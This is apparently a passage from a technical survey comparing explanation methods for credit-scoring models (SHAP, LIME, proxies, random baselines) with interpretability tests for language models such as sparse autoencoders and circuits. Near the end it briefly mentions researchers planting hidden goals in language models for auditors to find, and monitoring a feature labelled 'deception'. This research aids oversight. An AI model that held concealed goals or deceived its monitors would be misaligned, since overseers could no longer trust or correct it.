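Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, gave an early demonstration of this second kind of variation. They applied LIME and SHAP to two classifiers trained on artificial data with two inputs. The explanations of a linear classifier were steady, but those of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. To measure this, they proposed the largest ratio of the change in the explanation $\phi$ to the change in the input $x$:

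$$L(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, wanted a score that gives more weight to the leading reasons. They added random noise of about 3 percent to an applicant's numerical data, to imitate rounding and reporting delays, and repeated this 20 times. Their score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x')|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right)$$

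where the weight $w_j$ is proportional to 1 for the top variable, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. A score of 1 means that the explanation did not change at all. On German Credit, SHAP scored between 0.89 and 0.97 for four tree-based models, and LIME scored between 0.64 and 0.79. LIME also draws a new sample at every call, so its lower scores probably include some of the first kind of variation.

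A high score does not guarantee that the top reason stays the same. Suppose delinquency has an attribution of 0.20 and utilization 0.15, and noise changes them to 0.17 and 0.18. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so the weighted change is 0.03 and the original weighted size is 0.183. The score is 0.84, in the range that Văduva and colleagues label highly credible, even though the two reasons have switched places.

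The score also depends on the measure used. Averaged over three business datasets, XGBoost scored 0.85 on this index but only 0.16 on the 2018 measure, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The older measure uses the worst case over all the changes tried and weights every variable equally, so one erratic minor variable can largely determine the score.

An explanation may also need to change when the data changes. Suppose the two-fact model counts utilization of 80 percent or more as high. High utilization is then a reason for an applicant recorded at 81 percent, but not for the same applicant recorded at 79 percent. The prediction changes too, and an explanation that stayed the same would be unfaithful. This variation still matters to applicants, because a rounding error in the file can change their reasons. Averaging explanations over slightly different files would hide this sensitivity without removing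 it from the model.

### Retraining the model

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and training usually involves some randomness. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. The models were almost equally good at separating defaulters from other customers. For each model, Lin and Wang ranked 79 input variables by their total SHAP values across all accounts.

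The top and bottom of the ranking were stable. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four, and the least important variable came last every time. Ranks in the middle varied much more. One variable, which recorded whether the customer carried a revolving balance in August, took 25 different ranks between 15 and 61.

Lin and Wang summarised the agreement with Kendall's W:

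$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of models, $n$ is the number of variables, and $S$ measures how far apart the variables' rank totals are. $W$ is 1 if all the rankings are identical. The observed value of 0.9775 is close to 1, but with 79 variables it still corresponds to a typical difference of about five places between a variable's ranks in two models. The average also includes many rare variables that were always near the bottom.

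These rankings are for the whole model, so they do not show how often an individual applicant's reasons would change. Hwang and colleagues compared individual explanations. Retraining generally changed them more than rerunning SHAP did on German Credit, but rerunning SHAP changed them more on the much larger Give Me Some Credit dataset.

The explanation given to an applicant can change after retraining and still be correct, because two models can make the same decision for different reasons, and the notice has to give the reasons of the model that decided. But an applicant who fixes the stated problem and applies again may face a retrained model that weights the same information differently. Changing explanations are a bigger problem for someone who uses SHAP to learn which behaviour predicts default, because a conclusion that depends on the random seed is weak evidence about borrowers.

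### Switching method

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most considered methods to disagree if they chose different top variables, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Almost all ignored differences in the size of the attributions, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares are on different scales.

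Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients. They used enough samples for the results to stabilize, so sampling noise should explain little of the disagreement. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS rearrest data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 input variables to COMPAS's seven. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same positions. But LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over image regions, so how much two methods disagree also depends on the data.

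Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. Methods that report the model's slope agreed well with each other, as did methods that multiply the slope by the input, but the two groups often conflicted. Suppose a model equals $0.3a + 0.1b$, with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.9$. The slope is larger for $a$, but $b$ contributes more to the output (0.09 compared with 0.06). Both rankings are correct, but averaging them would measure neither slope nor contribution.

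In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants often preferred Kernel SHAP. Common reasons for choosing a method were that it had better theory or was newer, that its explanation matched their intuition, or that it was the usual choice for tabular data. Choosing by intuition is risky because it favours an explanation that looks sensible over one that reveals an unexpected fault in the model.

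Fourteen of the survey's respondents had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no clear way to do so. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The numbers are small, but the choice of method often seems to have depended on habit. The reasons an applicant is given could therefore depend on which analyst set up the system.

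### What averaging and grouping remove

Averaging helps when repeated runs scatter around the answer the lender wants, but it cannot correct an error that all the runs share. Hwang and colleagues tested a common shortcut that clusters similar people and replaces the reference data with 100 representative points. The explanations hardly changed between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89 percent of them had a different top three features from the explanation based on all the training data, compared with 6 percent when the reference points were ordinary random samples. The representative points had in effect changed who each applicant was compared with, so the more stable method answered the original question less accurately.

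LIME involves a similar trade-off, since a wider neighbourhood can make its explanations more stable but less specific to the applicant. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the settings that give the most stability while still fitting the model well near the applicant. Visani and colleagues warn that even a stable LIME explanation may not approximate the model well.

*Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) instead averages explanations from a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network, using home-equity credit records among other data. Averaging shrinks an attribution when its sign differs between models. This could help a developer see which reasons do not depend on the type of model, but the average would not suit a notice because it does not explain what any one of the models computed.

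Grouping helps with variables that can substitute for each other. In the earlier example where delinquency and utilization always occurred together, marginal SHAP assigned the pair's whole attribution to the one the model used, so the total would stay the same even if retraining switched the model to the other. The lender could report this total reliably, though "delinquency or utilization" is too vague a reason for someone who wants to know what to change. Grouping loses less detail in a case like the Taiwanese data. The variable with 25 ranks was one of several yes-or-no columns that together recorded a customer's payment status in August, and a lender could add up their attributions and still give a specific reason.

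Lenders also need to know how many reasons they can safely rank. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explainer 50 times per case and counted how many of the top variables had clearly separate attributions. On four datasets, none of them about lending, SHAP usually did at least as well as LIME, and both beat an explainer that gave random scores. The test measures only stability, so a program that gave each variable its own fixed score, whatever the model computed, would pass it perfectly.

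### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Training a sparse autoencoder also starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Learned features have no names, so the researchers matched each feature in one autoencoder with one in the other, using the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and the decoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

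For one layer of Pythia-160M, the autoencoders shared only 42 percent of their roughly 33,000 learned features. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger open model from Meta, they shared 30 percent of about 131,000. Training more autoencoders increased the overlap only slowly. With nine of them for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical autoencoder still appeared in none of the others.

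Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with longer lists of features. Autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty described earlier overlapped more than TopK autoencoders, a popular newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier studies, which used the older type and shorter lists, had found more than 90 percent overlap in GPT-2.

Features that only one autoencoder found were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active, yet the feature matched to it in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.10. A clear label therefore doesn't show that a second run would find the same feature.

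This experiment resembles rerunning SHAP, because the language model stays the same and only the explainer changes. But SHAP has a definite target once the lender has chosen a reference group, and larger samples bring the estimate closer to it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation between autoencoders to a training loss with many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve. Another run may settle on a different optimum, and averaging the two runs' feature lists would not recover a correct list. They conclude that an autoencoder offers a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

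Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each learned feature was to have a similar counterpart in another autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, though, they reflected structure that did reappear, so they were not just noise.

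Suppose, for example, that part of the activations varies in three dimensions, and one autoencoder describes it with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another uses (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), which are also perpendicular to one another. Both sets span the same space, but no direction in the first has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so none would count as shared.

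The remedy is then much like grouping a lender's interchangeable variables, because the whole stays stable even when the way it divides changes. A lender can usually tell from the variables' names which ones belong together, but a researcher has to find the grouping by comparing runs, and a three-dimensional space may have no simple meaning to report.

### Circuits as estimates

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) applies similar reasoning to circuits. Researchers usually want a circuit that explains a behaviour across many prompts. They score each component on individual prompts, combine the scores into an estimate $\hat{S}(e)$ for each component $e$, and then select the circuit:

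$$C = \mathcal{A}\bigl(\{\hat{S}(e)\}, \Lambda\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the selection procedure and $\Lambda$ denotes its settings, such as the minimum score. The circuit therefore depends on the selection settings, the sample of prompts and how the experimenter alters them, as well as the language model. According to the paper, researchers seldom report how uncertain their circuits are.

Suppose a component's importance averages 0.10 over all relevant prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.30 from prompt to prompt, and a researcher keeps components that score at least 0.08. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.03, so the researcher would drop this component in about a quarter of samples. With 1,600 prompts, the researcher would drop it in fewer than one in 200. But a researcher who set the minimum at 0.12 would drop it from almost every sample of 1,600. More prompts make the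 estimate more precise, but they do not determine which minimum is right.

### Why a threshold from lending does not transfer

Reporting how much results vary across reruns also works for language models. It applies to any explanation method that depends on arbitrary choices, such as SHAP's reference samples or an autoencoder's starting weights. A researcher can report how often each learned feature or circuit component reappeared, just as a lender can report how often each reason stayed in the top four.

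A stability threshold set for credit-scoring explanations can't be applied to language models, because the level of agreement expected by chance differs. In the LIME test, where each explanation picked seven of 20 variables, 42 percent agreement would be only slightly above the 35 percent expected by chance. Pythia's autoencoders also shared 42 percent of their features, but that is far above chance, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7.

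The consequences of leaving something out also differ. A lender can usually omit a minor, unstable reason from a notice, because the law requires only the principal ones. Someone monitoring a language model may be looking for a pattern that is rare in ordinary text. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features tend to be rare ones, so keeping only the stable features could discard the one that person needs.

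## Benchmark tests: do explanations beat a random choice?

An explanation can be stable and still wrong, so rerunning a method doesn't show whether its output is true of the model. A random baseline is a more direct check. Researchers score the real explanation and a deliberately uninformed one on the same task and compare the results. If the four variables that SHAP picks reveal no more about a rejection than four chosen at random, the lender has no reason to list them on a rejection notice.

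### Four drivers for each of 3,000 rejections

Blattner and Spiess, working with FinRegLab and Stanford, ran such a test on lending models and updated the results in July 2023. Their data came from one of the three national credit bureaus and covered people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted whether each person would seriously default on any card within two years. A boosted-tree model and a large neural network used 652 input variables, while a logistic regression and a small neural network used far fewer.

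The researchers set the approval threshold at a 10 percent probability of default and randomly drew 3,000 applicants whom the boosted-tree model placed above it. For each applicant, every tool had to name four drivers, the input variables most responsible for the rejection. Five technology companies submitted answers, and the researchers added four sets of their own using open-source software. All nine tools used SHAP or LIME.

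In the nearest-neighbor test, the researchers took each rejected applicant, found the person in the data who was most similar on the four drivers, and checked whether the model would accept that person. If the four drivers account for the rejection, the model should usually reject that person too, so a low acceptance rate is a good result. In the perturbation test, the researchers moved each numerical driver one standard deviation in the favourable direction, keeping it within the range found in the data, and measured how far the predicted probability of default fell.

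The two tests can disagree, as the earlier two-fact model shows. Suppose again that the lender rejects anyone above 0.12, that the applicant has both problems and a prediction of 0.40, and that the population is the portfolio-like one. The lender rejects everyone with a recent delinquency, so it accepts none of the applicant's look-alikes on delinquency. But it accepts 88 percent of the look-alikes on utilization, because 14 of every 16 people with high utilization have no delinquency. A variable that the model ignores would do slightly better on this test, with 84 percent accepted. In the perturbation test, however, lowering the applicant's utilization cuts the predicted risk by 25 percentage points, almost as much as the 30 points from removing the delinquency, while changing the ignored variable does nothing. The nearest-neighbor test roughly measures whether a driver is sufficient for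 the rejection, and the perturbation test whether it is necessary, much like the two directions of activation patching.

The table gives the average results. "Signed SHAP" means that the tool picked the four variables that raised the applicant's predicted risk the most.

| | Signed SHAP | LIME | Random variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: share of look-alikes accepted | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
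| Complex models: change in probability of default | −0.04 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Complex models: share of applicants moved below the threshold | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression: share of look-alikes accepted | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Logistic regression: change in probability of default | −0.07 | −0.12 | +0.01 |
| Logistic regression: share of applicants moved below the threshold | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

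On the complex models, all four signed SHAP tools did well, with 3 to 6 percent of look-alikes accepted. LIME barely beat the random choice, and changing the variables it selected slightly raised the predicted risk on average.

However, differences in how the tools ranked variables confound the comparison between SHAP and LIME. Two of the three LIME tools ranked variables by the absolute size of their scores, so their lists could include variables that had helped the applicant. Two SHAP tools did the same, and the model accepted between 15 and 24 percent of their look-alikes. Ignoring the sign therefore accounts for much of SHAP's advantage over LIME in the table. Blattner and Spiess do not report separate results for the one LIME tool that used signed scores, so we can't tell from the study how well LIME would have done with signed ranking. On the logistic regression, LIME's drivers also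 reduced the predicted risk more than those of signed SHAP, perhaps because LIME's straight-line fit suits a simple model.

A random variable is easy to outperform when there are 652 to draw from, so the researchers also ran a harder test. They replaced each driver with the variable most closely correlated with it and repeated the perturbation test. On the complex models, the drivers from signed SHAP outperformed their correlated replacements in every comparison, and those from LIME did so in 56 percent. This is better evidence that signed SHAP can distinguish between variables that carry similar information.

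The study also measured how often different tools named the same drivers. On complex models, two signed SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of the four drivers for the same applicant, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Grouping the variables into 14 categories raised these averages to 2.3 and 1.5, but any two lists will match more often when there are fewer categories. The correlations between drivers are more informative because the researchers computed a random baseline for them. On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers from different signed SHAP tools had an average correlation of 45, compared with 17 for random pairs of variables. Drivers from different LIME tools averaged 13, so they were no more closely related than variables picked at random.

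### A baseline that depended on SHAP

Nobody knows the true reasons for these rejections, so the study could only compare the tools with each other and with the baselines. The baselines in the perturbation test also depended partly on the methods, because the researchers used SHAP values to decide which direction of change was favourable for each random or correlated variable. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of a SHAP value can point the wrong way. Whenever it did, the researchers would have changed the variable in the harmful direction and made the baseline look weaker than it was. The nearest-neighbor test avoids this problem because it doesn't change any variables, and it gave the same ranking on the complex models.

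The findings are also limited because the comparison leaves out Integrated Gradients and Owen values, which some banks now use. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some variables from the companies, so the study tested drivers but not the reason codes that applicants would read. The models had also gone through much less testing and revision than a bank would require.

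### Why four changes rarely reversed a rejection

Changing the drivers identified by even the best tool moved only 15 percent of applicants below the threshold on the complex models. Many of the 3,000 applicants were far above it, and a model with hundreds of variables gives little weight to any four of them. The perturbation test also changed each driver without changing related variables. In reality, someone who pays off a card balance changes the current balance, the average balance and the utilization rate together.

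In a second task, the companies had to propose a feasible route to approval within a year. For the boosted-tree model, one tool kept to four changes per applicant, and 7 percent of applicants then passed. Another got 98 percent through but proposed an average of 235 changes each. The logistic regression was easier, and one tool got every applicant accepted with four changes, but 52 percent of those changes were larger than any the researchers had seen over a year in real files.

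On the complex models, for more than a third of applicants, none of the variables that drove the rejection appeared in the proposed route to approval. A tool can therefore identify what counted against someone without identifying what would get them accepted. US law requires lenders to explain only the first. The EU's Court of Justice suggested an explanation closer to the second, which could include hundreds of variables for a complex model.

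### The lenders' version of the test

FinRegLab later adapted the perturbation test to the way banks produce notices. Its 2026 framework describes this procedure:

1. Score a sample of applicants, compute their reason codes, and keep those whom the lender would reject.
2. Take one of a rejected applicant's stated reasons and find all the input variables behind it.
3. Replace those values with the values of a person drawn at random from the best applicants.
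4. Score the altered file and check that the score has improved and that the reason has fallen in the ranking.
5. Repeat with other good applicants to get an average improvement and a confidence interval.
6. Do the same for reasons too far down the list to appear on the notice, and check that they produce smaller improvements.

FinRegLab applies this to the applicant from its reason-code example. Replacing the card delinquencies reduces their combined SHAP value from 0.7 to zero, and high utilization becomes the top reason, with a value of 0.23. The altered file passes the check.

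Replacing all the variables behind a reason at once is more realistic than changing one at a time. The new values come from a single real person, so they are consistent with each other. For example, the file will not show more delinquencies in the last 30 days than in the last 90. But the new values may not fit the rest of the file. The altered applicant in the example has a spotless card record, a recent bankruptcy and card balances above the credit limit, which must be a rare combination.

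The fourth step is easy to pass because the replacement values come from the best applicants, so almost any replacement will improve a rejected applicant's score. In the two-fact model, replacing either the delinquency or the high utilization with a clean value lowers the predicted risk, so both reasons pass, whichever one the lender ranks first. The sixth step is more demanding because it compares the stated reasons with the candidate reasons that just missed the list. This comparison takes the place of a random baseline, which FinRegLab does not propose.

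The procedure also favours SHAP. Replacing the values behind one reason while keeping everything else measures

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$$

where $N$ is the full set of variables, $S$ is the set behind the reason, and $v$ is the average output when the good applicants fill in whatever is missing. This is the change that $S$ makes when it comes last, and it is one of the changes that SHAP averages. If the effects of the reasons simply add up and the reference group is the same, the two numbers are identical. Han and colleagues likewise found that methods did best on tests that resembled them. The lenders' test can therefore catch a programming error, a variable mapped to the wrong reason code or too small a sample, but it is weak evidence that SHAP is the right way to define a reason. FinRegLab acknowledges that the test does not supply a perfect ground truth, since high risk can show up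 in several variables at once.

### Planting features to see whether an autoencoder finds them

Researchers who study language models can get around the lack of a known correct answer by making artificial data that has one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Sparse autoencoders are networks that represent a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these, with varying strengths. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on the data and gave each one the number of features and the average number active, neither of which is known for a real model.

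The usual measure of success is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations $x$ that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ reproduces:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}$$

Planting the features makes a second measure possible. For each planted feature $f_i$, the researchers found the most similar learned direction $d_j$:

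$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \, \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

In the more realistic version of the data, a few features were common and most were rare. All four autoencoders explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the planted features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none, and one of them matched only three of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8.

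An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the features behind them. Suppose, for example, that the planted features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are active, so the activation is (1, 1). An autoencoder that has learned a diagonal feature can reproduce this activation exactly with one active feature instead of two. This lowers the training loss, but the diagonal feature has a similarity of only 0.71 with either planted feature. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of active features leaves less room for such alternatives.

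Their planted features were active independently, whereas real ones are probably correlated. The researchers therefore repeated the test on another artificial dataset with more structure, and TopK again came closest to the planted features. These tests can show that a method misses features that exist, but not that a real language model's activations are sums of such features, because the researchers built that assumption into the data.

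### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by preventing parts of an autoencoder from learning. The frozen-decoder baseline keeps the features' directions at their random starting values, and the frozen-encoder baseline does the same for the weights that determine when features are active. In the soft-frozen baseline, the directions can change, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

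The researchers compared these baselines with normal autoencoders on three tests besides reconstruction:

- Interpretability: a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and a second one uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts will do so. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5.
- Sparse probing: the researchers look for the single feature that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measure how accurately it sorts new ones. Guessing again scores 0.5.
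- Causal editing: they replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its inhabitants speaking French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

In the headline results, the best baseline for each test scored close to a fully trained autoencoder: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The table gives separate results for BatchTopK, a popular type of autoencoder, trained on a middle layer of Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B.

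| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate the chance that any of its $m$ random directions starts within a similarity $\tau$ of a given true feature in $n$ dimensions:

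$$P \le m\, e^{-n\tau^2/2}$$

With 73,728 directions, 2,304 dimensions and $\tau = 0.8$, this probability is below $10^{-315}$, so the soft-frozen decoder almost certainly cannot match a true feature exactly, but it can still move a long way towards one. If a starting direction $r$ is perpendicular to a true feature $f$, the direction $0.8r + 0.6f$ satisfies the constraint and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. The success of this baseline therefore shows that an approximate direction is good enough for these tests, but not that a random one is.

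The fully frozen versions are better controls, and freezing the part a test relies on lowers its score. Probing uses only the pattern of when features are active, and freezing the encoder lowers the score from 0.72 to 0.64. Causal editing also depends on what the features write back into the model, and freezing the decoder lowers that score to 0.55. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would leave every other fact intact, so random directions were almost useless for editing. In a later layer of Gemma, and in Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline can match them there with almost no editing ability.

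The probing result is harder to dismiss. A frozen decoder scored 0.69 even though all its directions were random, and a frozen encoder still did clearly better than guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. So a researcher who finds a "sentiment feature" by searching the whole list has to compare it with the best match from an equally large set of random features.

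### A language model that has learned nothing

Another baseline randomizes the model instead of the explanation. If a method produces equally convincing explanations for a trained network and for one with random weights, those explanations cannot be evidence of what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this check for methods that highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output.

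Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to sparse autoencoders. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on both versions, sampled 100 learned features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them. A good description should let the language model distinguish words that activate the feature from words marked at random.

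In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap was clearest in the smallest models and narrower at 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers also gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent representation. The descriptions of this model's features scored close to chance.

The comparison with this control suggests where the random models' good scores come from. A network with random weights still turns the same word into the same vector every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and the feature is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the total activation that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

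$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. In random models, it generally stayed lower. So the autoencoders found something different in trained models, but the interpretability score did not reflect the difference. Entropy cannot replace that score, though, because it was also high in the control, whose features meant nothing.

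### Information that a model holds but does not use

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (2026) combines the two kinds of test. It applies a sparse autoencoder to a small financial network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings inferred from option prices, for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. As in a credit model, the relevant quantities are named in advance, so the researchers could check whether the learned features matched them.

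The standard procedure looked successful. It found five families of concepts that reappeared when the researchers changed the random seed. These included interest rates, the level of the index fund and "moneyness", which is how far an option's agreed price is from the current market price. Simple linear models using the learned features also explained 27 to 49 percent of the variation in four of the known quantities in new data.

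The researchers then patched individual features and compared the effects with those of patching randomly chosen ones. The moneyness features changed the forecast 4.49 times as much as the random ones did, while features for the other four families had no more effect than random ones. Patching moneyness together with an earlier measure of how volatility varied across options also had a larger effect than patching 300 random pairs.

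This resembles the earlier credit model, in which utilization always had the same value as delinquency. Anyone could have worked out an applicant's utilization from the model's output, but the model used only delinquency. Sparse probing can likewise show only that information about a concept is present in the activations, whereas patching tests whether the model uses it. The volatility study covers a single small network, but it shows how a random control can distinguish information that is present from information the model uses, even when a concept is stable, has a clear name and can be read from the features.

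### The case for the autoencoders

Neither language-model paper concludes that sparse autoencoders find nothing. Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that they are criticizing the usual tests, not the method. In their statistical comparisons, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better than a frozen one in 21 of 30 cases for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, even with only three runs of each. Heap and colleagues do not deny that autoencoders capture more from trained models.

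Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that did find a clear difference between trained and random networks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, found that interpretability scores separated trained one-layer language models from random ones. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied networks that model chess games and found that autoencoders extracted far more structure from the trained versions. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language. Individual words are rare and meaningful on their own, so easy features can be found in text even with a random network, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces, need not be rare. Their own results also showed larger gaps in small networks, consistent with the one-layer finding. If the gap keeps narrowing as networks grow, interpretability scores will be least informative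 for frontier models, though none of these studies tested a model anywhere near that large.

Planted-feature tests have also had better results. In artificial data, Heap and colleagues found that an ordinary autoencoder recovered the planted features almost perfectly when it had enough learned features and a sparsity penalty in the right range. Korznikov and colleagues say that such tests typically use only about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas theirs used 32 times as many, a ratio common in work on real models. The right penalty is also easier to find when the planted features are known.

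Another defence is that an autoencoder might represent a concept through a group of features, which would make it unfair to test them one at a time. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features add up to a reproducible whole is consistent with this. When Korznikov and colleagues probed with the best five features instead of one, the fully trained autoencoders beat the best baseline by 3 to 8 percent, which gives the defence only modest support. They add that the defence would undermine researchers' practice of labelling, monitoring and adjusting features individually.

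Heap and colleagues raise a subtler possibility. A random network still computes something, because it passes on the structure of the text it receives. The single-word features that an autoencoder finds in the network may correctly describe that computation. On this view, the explanation is faithful, and the mistake is to assume that a faithful explanation must describe something the network learned.

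### What it takes to beat chance

A random baseline needs only a score for explanations and an uninformed explanation that the researcher can score in the same way. Both are available for credit models and for language models, so researchers can use the practice in either field. The sizes of the margins don't transfer between fields because they depend on the test. The difference between 0.04 and 0.33 in the lending study and the difference between 0.72 and 0.69 in sparse probing are on different scales and relative to different controls.

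The baseline has to match the real explanation in everything but the information under test. For this reason, Heap and colleagues kept the random weights the same size as those in the trained model. The lending study partly broke this rule by using SHAP to set the direction of its controls. Comparing the best of 70,000 learned features with one random feature also breaks it. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines alongside any new autoencoder, on the same data and with several seeds, and reporting the gap for each test separately.

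When an explanation only matches the baseline, either it is uninformative or the test cannot detect the information in it. For interpretability scores, the token-entropy result suggests that the test missed information. For LIME's drivers on complex credit models, two different tests and the correlations all agreed, so it is more likely that the versions the study tried were uninformative.

Beating the random baseline does not prove that an explanation is faithful. For the model that uses only delinquency, "high utilization" would pass the nearest-neighbor test perfectly, because everyone with high utilization also has a delinquency and the model rejects them all. Randomly chosen variables would do much worse. The perturbation test would expose the error, since changing utilization alone has no effect, but it would have to score a kind of applicant that does not exist. A test is more decisive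 when researchers can plant the correct answer in the model beforehand. Some have gone beyond features and planted whole goals in language models for auditors to find.

An explanation method that does well on average can also fail in individual cases. Signed SHAP's 4 percent acceptance rate means that for about 120 of the 3,000 rejected applicants, the model would approve a look-alike who matches them on all four stated drivers. The law entitles each of those people to the reasons for their own rejection. Someone monitoring a language model has a similar problem, because a high average score over 100 or 200 sampled features does not show that the one feature labelled "deception" responds to deception.

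## Stand-in models in credit and in language-model research

Lenders once used proxy models to explain complex credit models, but they now widely reject proxies as a source of reasons for credit decisions. Language-model researchers have their own version, called a replacement model. Anthropic used one to find the Dallas circuit.

### A proxy's reasons next to the network's

McBurnett, Turner and colleagues compared the two kinds of reasons directly in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, presented at a 2021 credit-scoring conference in Edinburgh. Their neural network used 30 input variables to predict whether a US borrower would fall at least 120 days behind on any loan within two years. Its proxy was a logistic regression with the same 30 variables. For each consumer, they listed the variables that lowered the score by the most points in each model,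 measured from the best possible value. The table shows one consumer's lists.

| Rank | Neural network | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of collections | Card utilization |
| 2 | Little or no information on mortgages | Number of collections |
| 3 | Age of card accounts | Age of card accounts |
| 4 | Share of accounts with credit unions | Age of revolving account activity |

If the lender sent her the proxy's list, she might pay down her cards first, although utilization is not among the network's top four reasons. Another consumer's two lists had no reasons in common. The paper reports an overall mismatch rate of 95 percent.

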